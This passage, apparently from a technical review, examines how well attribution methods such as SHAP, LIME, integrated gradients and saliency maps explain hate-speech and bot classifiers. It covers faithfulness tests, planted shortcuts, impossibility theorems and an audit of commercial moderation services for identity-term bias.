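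A user's connections can also cause classification errors. *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media* (2021) acknowledges that its graph model can fail when a hateful user has mostly non-hateful neighbours, or a non-hateful user has mostly hateful ones. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (2018) finds hateful users densely connected by retweets, but warns that scoring users could lead to suspensions for "contextual" factors instead of anything they wrote.

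Mishra and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations of abusive comments need information about users and communities. They want an explanation to show evidence of intent, the abusive phrases, the target and the stereotype behind the abuse. Word highlights mainly show the abusive phrases. "You're a pig!" may be an ordinary insult or a religious slur, depending on the target. In another of their examples, someone reports an accident and adds that women can't drive, which could be a joke at her own expense if the writer is a woman.

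They suggest LIME or integrated gradients for models that use hand-made user features, and GNNExplainer for models that use the social graph. They also warn against relying on simple traits such as gender, but their driving example does this, which creates some tension in their case. They prefer patterns learned from the graph, but these can also encode gender and are harder to inspect. They object to classifying users as abusive, because a platform might then shut someone out of even a conversation meant to repair the harm. Their argument therefore supports using an account's context to judge a comment, but gives little support to account-level models.

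*Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection* (Mosca, Wich and Groh, 2021) compares a classifier that used only a tweet's words with one that also used the author's vocabulary and follower network. On a dataset of racist and sexist tweets, the extra inputs raised the F1 score from 0.829 to 0.872 overall and from 0.703 to 0.832 for sexist tweets. To explain individual predictions, the researchers estimated Shapley values for the tweet's words and added two bars to the chart, one for the whole vocabulary and one for the whole network. These two inputs played a significant part in some predictions, which highlighting only the tweet's words would not have shown.

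The vocabulary includes words from all the author's tweets in the dataset, including the one being explained, so some of a word's effect may show up in the vocabulary bar. Roughly 2,000 authors wrote the nearly 17,000 tweets, and the researchers split the data at random, so the classifier may also have learned to recognise particular people. Mosca and colleagues found that user information reduced the bias in how the model treated text but introduced a new bias.

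### Evidence that a single account doesn't contain

Botometer, a public tool that scores Twitter accounts for automation, lets users say whether they think an account is a bot, a human or a "cyborg", meaning a mixture of the two. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, analysed 5,710 such responses and used a language model to sort the reasons people gave. The table shows how often they gave some of them:

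| Reason given | All feedback | Bot | Cyborg | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting rate or volume | 9.4% | 15.3% | 22.3% | 4.0% |
| Political content | 10.7% | 12.9% | 28.7% | 5.4% |
| Coordination between accounts | 8.6% | 11.1% | 26.6% | 3.1% |
| Takeover or hijacking | 1.4% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Scripted private messages | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These reasons come from people who chose to comment, and nobody checked whether they were right. People cited political content about as often as coordination as a reason for the "cyborg" label, though political content is poor evidence of automation. The table is still a useful list of things to look for, and its last three rows describe evidence that ordinary per-account classifiers don't use.

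Detecting coordination requires comparing accounts. If 50 accounts post the same sentence within a minute, each may look normal by itself. Yang and colleagues say their detector can't find coordination, and they left one dataset out of their experiments because its bots were coordinated. SHAP can't fix this, since it can only divide the score among the model's inputs. DEC has a better chance of catching such a group, because its features include other accounts that share a device or IP address.

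Hijacking is a change in one account over time, which a single snapshot can miss. Suppose a gardener has tweeted twice a day for eight years when a thief takes over her account and posts 100 cryptocurrency adverts a day. After three days, the account's lifetime average has risen only from 2.0 to 2.1 tweets a day. Yang and colleagues' detector uses that average, so its tweet-frequency feature would barely change. Botometer uses recent tweets, so the adverts might affect its score, but according to Elmas a score based on the account's current state can't show how the account has changed.

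A classifier built on public data has no access to scripted private messages. Someone who received three identical replies in a private chat may have better evidence than the classifier, but highlighting the classifier's inputs cannot show that evidence because the chat is not among them.

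## Testing whether a highlight reflects the model

A highlight can mark only a classifier's inputs, and it may mark the wrong ones. Researchers test for this by changing the input or the model and checking whether the results are consistent with the highlight.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common test removes words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen label for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

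comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

For example, a model might score a post 0.9 in full, 0.3 without the highlighted words, and 0.8 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model relied on the highlighted words. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because it means those words alone almost reproduced the score. Sufficiency is negative if the highlighted words alone score higher than the whole post.

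A highlight can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In "Those immigrants are vermin", highlighting only "vermin" gives a good comprehensiveness of 0.7 but a poor sufficiency of 0.6, because the word has most of its effect in combination with "immigrants". For the toy nudity classifier, highlighting only the left skin patch gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a poor comprehensiveness, also 0, because the right patch keeps the score at 1 when the left one is removed.

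Attributions are scores on a continuous scale, so the tester has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many words as people typically marked in the same dataset, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The ferret library, from Attanasio and colleagues, uses steps of 10% and first discards words with negative attributions. For "Great movie for a great nap!", one version of integrated gradients made every attribution negative, and ferret reports a sufficiency of 1.00. The probability for the full sentence was only 0.92, so it can't have fallen by 1.00. Presumably the filter left no words to test and the software returned a default value.

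DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients and attention with random highlights. On film reviews, average comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random highlights. LIME came first on six of the seven datasets. However, LIME fits a formula to the scores of texts with missing words, so a test that removes words gives it an advantage.

### Deletion curves and damaged inputs

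For images, the usual version of this test is a deletion curve, which DeYoung and colleagues trace to work by Samek and colleagues in 2016. Software removes regions of the image one at a time, starting with those with the highest attribution, and records the classifier's score after each removal. If the highlight is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

For example, a photo might have a nudity score of 0.90. Removing 10%, 20% and 30% of it in the order given by the highlight lowers the score to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, an average fall of 0.53. Removing the same amounts in random order lowers it to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70, an average fall of 0.13. The random order shows how much the score falls simply because the picture is damaged, so the evidence for the highlight is the difference of 0.40.

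Even with that comparison, the damaged inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data. A photo full of grey squares may get a low score because it looks strange, and a post with five words missing may be gibberish. The damage can also raise scores. In *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026), masking random parts of Chinese posts raised the classifier's average confidence that the posts were toxic from 0.887 to 0.902.

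One remedy, as with occlusion, is to fill the gaps with generated content. Hooker and colleagues (2019) instead removed the highlighted parts from the training data and trained a new model for each amount removed. Because each new model was trained on inputs with parts missing, a fall in its accuracy suggests that the removed parts contained useful information.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one on the platform. If the platform's classifier relies on bare skin, a faithful highlight marks the skin. But a classifier retrained on photos with the skin removed might learn to recognise beds instead and stay just as accurate, so the faithful highlight would fail the test. Retraining is better suited to comparing saliency methods in general than to checking a highlight on a deployed classifier.

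### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues kept the images the same and replaced the model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. They compared the maps before and after using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity.

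Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps passed because they changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced practically the same maps even when every layer was random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues showed Guided Grad-CAM maps to online workers in both of their user studies, so the workers were favourably rating maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned.

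With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signed attributions had lost their correlation with the originals almost at once. The outline remained because integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input. A moderator looking at such a map could easily take it for a sensible explanation from a working model.

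In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what a handwritten zero looks like, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the zero as evidence for its label. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* notes that the methods that fail these tests had performed very well on other measures.

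*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of these tests depends on the images used. Its experiment used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation marked the right object for each model, and its maps looked different from those of a random model, so it passed. When a photo contains only one object, similar maps may be correct even for quite different models. This only partly defends Guided Backpropagation, which gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" when both were labels of a single network.

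*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the original pattern, as every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified produced different highlights when the model's weights were randomised. But the test is easy to pass, since a method that coloured each pixel with a meaningless number computed from the weights would also pass.

### Planting a shortcut

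None of these tests provides a correct answer to compare the highlight with. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created one by planting a shortcut in the training data. They inserted invented tokens into copies of real texts and labelled the copies according to those tokens. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

Models trained on the planted examples labelled new texts containing the shortcut with at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained without them got 50%, no better than guessing. The first group must therefore have used the planted tokens, so a faithful highlight should rank these tokens at the top.

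The shortcut could be a single token, a token that counted only if another was present, or two tokens whose order determined the label. The table shows results for one of the datasets, Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The numbers are precision, the average share of the top-ranked tokens (one or two, depending on the shortcut) that had been planted. BERT is a transformer and the LSTM is a recurrent network.

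| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
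| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The best method for one model is among the worst for the other. An engineer who chose integrated gradients because it worked well on the LSTM would miss most of the planted tokens in BERT. A method that finds a single planted token may still fail to find a pair.

Settings matter as much as the choice of method. On BERT, gradients find nearly every planted token when summarised by their L2 norm, but fewer than half when summarised by their mean. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used means, found single planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time. Replacing the zero baseline of integrated gradients with BERT's mask token raised single-token precision from 0.41 to 0.69. Increasing the number of altered copies of the text that LIME uses from 100 to 1,000 raised its single-token precision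 from 0.67 to 0.98.

These results come from a single training run of each model. The planted shortcuts are also unusually easy to find, because they consist of invented tokens and a complete shortcut always determines the label. A classifier's slight bias against a dialect might be spread over dozens of ordinary words. A method that misses the planted tokens is therefore unlikely to find such a bias, and even a method that finds them may miss it.

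### Disagreement between methods

Bastings and colleagues also ran four methods on a film review that mentions "eastwood". The L2 norm of the gradient ranked the name highest of all the tokens, LIME and gradient times input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that actors' names were swaying the classifier could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method used.

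Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, measured agreement between explanation methods on hate speech using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Attention and gradient times input agreed most, with a τ of about 0.45, meaning they ranked roughly 72% of pairs in the same order. LIME's agreement with the other methods was near zero or negative.

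Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that LIME works with whole words, while the other methods also mark parts of words. Another possible reason is that they gave LIME only 128 altered copies of each post, close to the number that Bastings and colleagues found too small.

When methods disagree, at least one is unsuitable for the question, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and gradient times input had identical precision in every planted-shortcut test. On the toxicity data, both missed more than half of the planted tokens.

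Highlights can also change when a platform retrains its classifier. If "border" and "crossing" nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on "border" and the next an equally accurate model that relies mostly on "crossing". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every input) at once. Averaging the rankings of many retrained models makes the result more stable, but the average may not describe the model the platform uses.

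### An impossibility result

Two imaginary account-level models both give a score of 0.1 to an account that never posts and 0.6 to an otherwise identical account that posts ten times an hour. The score rises steadily with the posting rate in model A, but in model B it rises to 0.8 at eight posts an hour and then falls.

With the silent account as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients give the posting rate an attribution of 0.5 in both models, because the attributions must add up to the difference in score and nothing else about the accounts differs. But if the busy account slows down to nine posts an hour, its score falls in model A and rises in model B. The account's owner can't tell from the attribution which will happen.

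Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their result covers methods that are both complete (the attributions must add up, as they do here) and linear (if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have got by itself). SHAP and integrated gradients are two such methods. In general, someone who sees only these attributions can do no better than random guessing at how a small change in one input would affect the score. A positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the score, and a zero attribution doesn't mean that the model ignores that input.

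The proof makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. A black image usually satisfies the second condition.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with very different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size are, but linear models are not, and attributions work properly for linear models.

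The guarantee that Bilodeau and colleagues rule out is demanding, since the user's guess would have to be right for every model in the class. The guess might be much more reliable for a particular trained classifier than for model B. However, they also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to deleting a word, because a word can only be present or absent. But reading a word's attribution as the effect of deleting it can still be a mistake. "Immigrants" had a Shapley value of 0.35, while deleting it lowered the score by 0.6. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing the score to groups of inputs instead of single ones.

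Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model repeatedly. For the busy account, that means scoring it again with its posting rate set to nine posts an hour. Plain gradients also give the right answer for very small changes, so they can be more reliable here than more sophisticated methods.

### HateXplain: words marked by people

Most tests of highlights on moderation data use the same dataset, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). It contains 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers marked the words that justified the label, about five or six per post. These were not always the workers who had chosen the label.

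Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers and compared each model's top five tokens with the human marks. They also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table shows their recurrent network and BERT, each trained first on labels only and then on labels plus the human marks. "Match" is the token F1 score, which measures overlap with the marked words.

| Model and training | Highlight | Accuracy | Match | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is good) |
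|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, labels only | Attention | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent, labels only | LIME | 0.621 | 0.386 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent, with human marks | Attention | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent, with human marks | LIME | 0.629 | 0.407 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT, labels only | Attention | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, labels only | LIME | 0.690 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
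| BERT, with human marks | Attention | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, with human marks | LIME | 0.698 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

They conclude that models that classify well do not always explain well. With attention, the most accurate model had the worst sufficiency and matched the human marks less closely than a less accurate recurrent network. But the same model had the best comprehensiveness with LIME, so its poor results were partly due to attention rather than the model.

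Comparing comprehensiveness between models is also a bit unfair, because the probability a model gives its label can drop by more if it starts at 0.95 than if it starts at 0.60. The finding is therefore more convincing for plausibility than for faithfulness.

### When the annotators disagree

People often mark different words in the same post. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied this in HateXplain and in a Portuguese dataset of Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. They trained models on the majority's marks and on graded marks, where a word counts for more if more people marked it. They scored the models' attention highlights with "hard" metrics, which remove whole words, and "soft" ones, which fade each word in proportion to its attention weight.

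Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were negatively correlated. With the hard metrics, the correlation was −0.52 on HateXplain and −0.74 on the Portuguese data. With the soft metrics, it was −0.67 and −0.90. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, so highlights that scored well on one measure mostly scored well on the other, although Muscato and colleagues call this a trade-off.

The main disagreement is between the hard and soft versions of the same measure. For comprehensiveness, their correlation was 0.41 on HateXplain and 0.01 on the Portuguese data. For sufficiency, it was −0.46 and −0.21, so models that did well on the hard version tended, if anything, to do worse on the soft one. For example, on HateXplain, a model trained to align its attention with the majority's marks scored better on hard sufficiency than a model trained to predict hidden marks (−0.013 against 0.067),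 but worse on soft sufficiency (0.283 against 0.145).

All these correlations come from only about ten model configurations. With ten, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the −0.52 and all four comparisons of hard with soft metrics could be due to chance. The study provides some evidence that comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure related things, but little evidence that models would rank similarly under hard and soft metrics.

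Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate 40 highlights for faithfulness, among other qualities. The raters saw only the post, the label and the highlighted words, so their faithfulness ratings measured plausibility instead.

### Training a model to match human highlights

If a model's highlights don't match the words that people mark, a developer can train it until they do. The training then minimises

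total loss = classification error + λ × mismatch between the model's highlight and the human one

where λ sets how much the match matters. This rewards plausibility directly, so it is hardly surprising when plausibility rises. Faithfulness might rise too, if the model comes to base its decisions on the marked words. But the model can also reduce the mismatch by changing only the highlight. Mathew and colleagues, for instance, trained the attention weights in BERT's last layer. By then every token contains information from the others, so BERT could give "vermin" a high weight and still base its score on a dialect word elsewhere in the post.

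Training on the human marks made their recurrent network's attention more plausible but not more faithful. It matched the marks much better (0.506 against 0.369), but comprehensiveness barely changed and sufficiency got worse. BERT's attention matched the marks less well after this training. The best sign of greater faithfulness is that the comprehensiveness of BERT's LIME highlights rose from 0.436 to 0.500, since the training did not target LIME. However, those highlights matched the human marks slightly less than before, so BERT had not simply learned to rely on the words that people chose.

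Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn a Chinese toxicity classifier's own highlights into complete toxic phrases, then trained the classifier to have large gradients on those phrases and small ones elsewhere. They used human-marked phrases only for testing. The F1 score for finding these phrases rose from 52.3 to 77.9, but about half of that gain came from a better rule for joining high-scoring characters into phrases, which did not change the model.

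They also tested faithfulness by masking the extracted phrases. This lowered the classifier's confidence more after the special training than before it, whereas masking the same number of random tokens slightly raised its confidence. This is the best evidence in these studies that training on highlights can increase faithfulness, but it isn't conclusive. The trained model also found much more of the toxic text (its character-level recall rose from 58% to 84%), so the test probably masked more of each post for it than for the original model. Masking equal amounts for both models would settle whether this explains the larger drop in confidence.

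Qureshi and colleagues trained classifiers on HateXplain and on posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, using four kinds of highlight in turn. Classification F1 rose by up to two points. On the English posts, the model trained with attention matched human marks best, with a token F1 of up to 0.60. Also on the English posts, confidence fell most, by up to 0.74, in the model trained with integrated gradients when the researchers removed the highlighted words.

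They conclude that the training improved both plausibility and faithfulness. But they publish no highlight scores for the models without this training, so their results cannot show an improvement in either. They also report no comparison with random words, and their method of selecting words made a large difference. On the Hinglish posts, the fall for integrated gradients was 0.41 when they removed a fixed number of words and 0.82 when they removed all words above a cut-off.

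### Whether any ranking of methods holds

| Study | Model | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | LSTM, alone or on top of BERT | Removing words | LIME, on six of seven datasets |
| Bastings and colleagues | BERT | Planted shortcut | Gradient, L2 norm |
| Bastings and colleagues | LSTM, toxicity data | Planted shortcut | Integrated gradients |
| Attanasio and colleagues | BERT, ten hateful posts | Removing words | SHAP, with gradients close behind |
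| Qureshi and colleagues | RoBERTa, English posts | Removing words | Integrated gradients |
| Qureshi and colleagues | XLM-R, Hinglish posts | Removing words | Integrated gradients or gradient times input, depending on how many words they removed |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Image networks | Random weights | Gradients and Grad-CAM |

The ranking of methods differs across these studies. LIME did best in DeYoung and colleagues' tests but worst on Qureshi and colleagues' English posts. Attention was the weakest of three methods in DeYoung and colleagues' tests, but on HateXplain it did about as well as LIME for ordinary BERT.

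The size of the gradient looks like a good first choice for BERT, where it did very well on planted shortcuts and nearly as well as SHAP on the ten hateful posts. Averaging the gradient's components did badly for both kinds of text model that Bastings and colleagues tested. For images, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are hard to recommend.

These studies did not test CLIP-based image classifiers or language models that write out their reasoning, so even the narrower patterns may not hold for them. A developer can find out by planting a shortcut in a copy of her classifier and checking which method finds it, which requires an extra training run.

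## Using highlights to find bias and error

Researchers have mostly used highlights to look for one kind of bias, in which a classifier treats an identity term as evidence of hate. Training data makes this fault likely. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain for sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups and found that annotators had labelled 85% of these sentences as hate speech. A classifier could do quite well on such data by flagging nearly every mention of these groups.

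### Training a classifier to rely less on identity terms

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab. The classifier then flagged a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred among Africans, which contained the word "black". To find out how much the classifier relied on such words, they used a version of occlusion called SOC:

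φ(w) = average of [ s(x) − s(x without w) ], over versions of x with different words around w

Here s is the difference between the classifier's raw scores for "hate" and "not hate", and a language model supplies the different neighbouring words. Averaging over many neighbours removes most of the joint effects, so the attribution shows how the word by itself affects s.

The 20 words with the highest average attributions included "jews", "muslim", "mosques", "mexican" and several slurs. They also included "nitrous" and "niro", perhaps because BERT splits these words into pieces and one of the pieces also occurs in a slur.

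To see whether this affected decisions, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing 25 identity terms. They assumed these articles contained no hate speech outside quotations. The classifier wrongly flagged about 22% of them.

They tried two remedies. One was to delete the 25 terms from all the texts. The other was to penalise the classifier during training for giving those terms large attributions:

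total loss = classification error + α × sum of φ(w)² over the identity terms

| Training | F1 on Gab posts | News articles correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty on plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty on SOC, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The stronger SOC penalty was as effective as deletion at keeping the news articles from being wrongly flagged, and it reduced accuracy on Gab by less. The weaker penalty had better results in both columns, but its gain on Gab is within the normal variation between training runs.

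After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by attribution. This is poor evidence that the model became less biased, because the training directly rewarded low attributions. The test on news articles is much better evidence because it doesn't use highlights. Highlights also played a limited part in discovering the fault, since Kennedy and colleagues took their 25 terms from a simple word-counting model and then used attributions to confirm that BERT had a similar problem.

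### Necessity and sufficiency

A large attribution for an identity term isn't always a fault. A good classifier should depend on "women" when it flags "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. It should not flag every sentence that mentions women. A single attribution can't distinguish between these two kinds of dependence, so Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give each word two scores:

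- Necessity is how often the classifier stops flagging the post when this word changes.
- Sufficiency is how often it still flags the post when this word stays and the others change.

For example, a language model might write ten versions of "I hate women" that replace "women", such as "I hate surprises", and ten that keep it, such as "I work with women". If the classifier doesn't flag nine of the first ten, the necessity of "women" is 0.9. If it still flags three of the second ten, the sufficiency of "women" is 0.3. A good classifier should produce roughly these scores.

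The full method often changes several words at once and averages about 100 altered versions for each word. The language model that generates these versions was trained only on harmless posts. Otherwise it might complete a sentence about women with a new insult, which the classifier would correctly flag.

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, each labelled for either hate speech or general abuse. They calculated the scores on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences written to expose particular weaknesses in classifiers. They expected high sufficiency for a group's name to predict false positives on harmless sentences about that group. The table compares sufficiency with SHAP and LIME for the word "Muslims".

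| Training data and label | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.042 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.087 | 96% |

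Sufficiency clearly separates the one classifier with a low error rate from the rest. SHAP gives the classifiers in the second and fourth rows almost the same value, although one flagged more than three times as many harmless sentences as the other. LIME gives "Muslims" a slightly negative value in the third row, where the classifier flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims.

Low necessity should predict a different mistake, flagging hostile language whatever its target. The classifier with the lowest necessity for both "women" and "Muslims" flagged 37% of complaints about objects, while the classifier with the highest flagged none. Necessity is a less reliable predictor between these extremes. Two classifiers had almost identical scores of about 0.82, but one flagged 28% of insults to individuals and the other 61%. Both were trained on labels for abuse in general, so flagging these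 insults wasn't really an error for them.

If an auditor already has harmless sentences about Muslims, she can run them through the classifier and count the flags. This takes one query per sentence and measures false positives directly, while sufficiency takes about 100 queries per word to predict them. The two scores are more useful when she has a flagged post and wants to know what kind of mistake the classifier might be making.

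### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues used both direct tests and highlights in their audit of moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. Their texts came from four datasets:

- Civil Comments contains fairly long comments from news sites.
- HateXplain contains short posts, many of them openly hateful.
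- SBIC contains stereotypes and implied insults.
- ToxiGen contains machine-written sentences, many of which express hate without slurs.

They first measured how often each service was wrong. Each cell below gives the share of harmless texts the service flagged, then the share of hateful ones it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
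| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective API | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

(OpenAI's ToxiGen figures don't fit the rest of the results. On a balanced dataset they would mean an accuracy of about 81%, but the published accuracy is 70%, so the service may have missed more than 33%.)

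The services flagged too much on HateXplain and missed a lot of implied hate in the other sets. Google's service was the most likely to flag harmless text. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Some of these errors come from the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences, but its AUROC was 83%, so it usually ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones. A platform could catch more hateful sentences by lowering its threshold.

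**Swapping words.** The second experiment replaced one identity term with another and left the rest of the sentence alone. Hartmann and colleagues made 34 pairs of words, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one, and used them to create 34,928 pairs of sentences. For each pair they calculated

difference = score with the dominant group's word − score with the marginalised group's word

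The average difference for "gay" was −0.24, which is what results if a service scores a harmless sentence 0.10 with "straight" and 0.34 with "gay". Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores in every service and in both sets of sentences, while words for Latino people often lowered them slightly. Amazon's service had the largest differences, for words about Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's had the smallest overall.

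The differences were mostly smaller in hateful sentences. If a slur already gives a sentence a score of 0.95, an identity term can't raise it much, so an auditor who swapped words only in hateful posts could miss a serious bias.

Google's service showed little bias against Muslims in this experiment, despite its many false positives on texts about them. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused those errors. Alternatively, a service that gives high scores to nearly everything may show only small differences when someone swaps a word.

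Finally, the researchers ran SHAP on posts from HateXplain and ToxiGen that the services had misclassified. This took over a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests each to Perspective and Microsoft's service. The word swaps took roughly 350,000 queries across all five services.

When attributions were averaged across groups of similar words, "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to false positives. Words that weren't on the list of identity terms, such as "israeli", "mohammed" and "mentally", were also among the top contributors. In the hateful posts that services had missed, words like "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores.

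Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 missed posts with the highlights on, and classified each by type of error. For example, Amazon's service flagged a sentence reporting that Jews face more discrimination than any other religious group in the United States, and SHAP coloured "Jews" and "discriminated" red. Neutral sentences in which only the identity term raised the score made up 27% of Microsoft's sampled false positives but 6% of Perspective's. Descriptive statements made up 35% of Google's sampled false positives.

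SHAP therefore identified candidate words that nobody had thought to swap, explained some of the missed posts, and helped sort the errors. It added much less to the main finding, that services rely on identity terms, which the word swaps had already shown with fewer queries.

The researchers ran SHAP only on mistakes, so the results don't show whether "gay" raises scores any more in wrongly flagged posts than in correctly flagged ones. The coders used the highlights to decide the type of each error, so if SHAP was unfaithful, their percentages are wrong too. They also thought 2% to 13% of each service's "false positives" really were hateful, which means some of the errors were in the datasets' labels.

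At least two of the five services are closing. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective shuts down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help its users move to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) considers what the closure means for researchers, who have long used Perspective's scores as a measuring tool.

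Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. It has replaced the service with Azure AI Content Safety. Amazon still documents Comprehend's toxicity detection in AWS's *DetectToxicContent*. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* lists three Comprehend features that closed to new customers in April 2026, and toxicity detection is not among them.

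The error rates from 2024 therefore mostly describe older systems. An auditor could, with little effort, send the same sentence pairs to the replacements to check whether they are also biased against the word "gay".

### Checking highlights against word swaps

Hartmann and colleagues used highlights and word swaps side by side, but did not measure how well one predicted the other. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* measured this for 16 variants of explanation methods and five models: BERT, RoBERTa and three small language models. The small language models answered without writing out any reasoning. The study used comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion, and excluded those with slurs for these groups.

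They measured the bias of each prediction by changing the group:

unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups |

Here f is the model's probability for the label it gave the original comment x, and x′ is the same comment about another group. If a comment about Muslims has a toxicity probability of 0.80, and the Christian and Jewish versions have 0.50 and 0.60, which average 0.55, the unfairness is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

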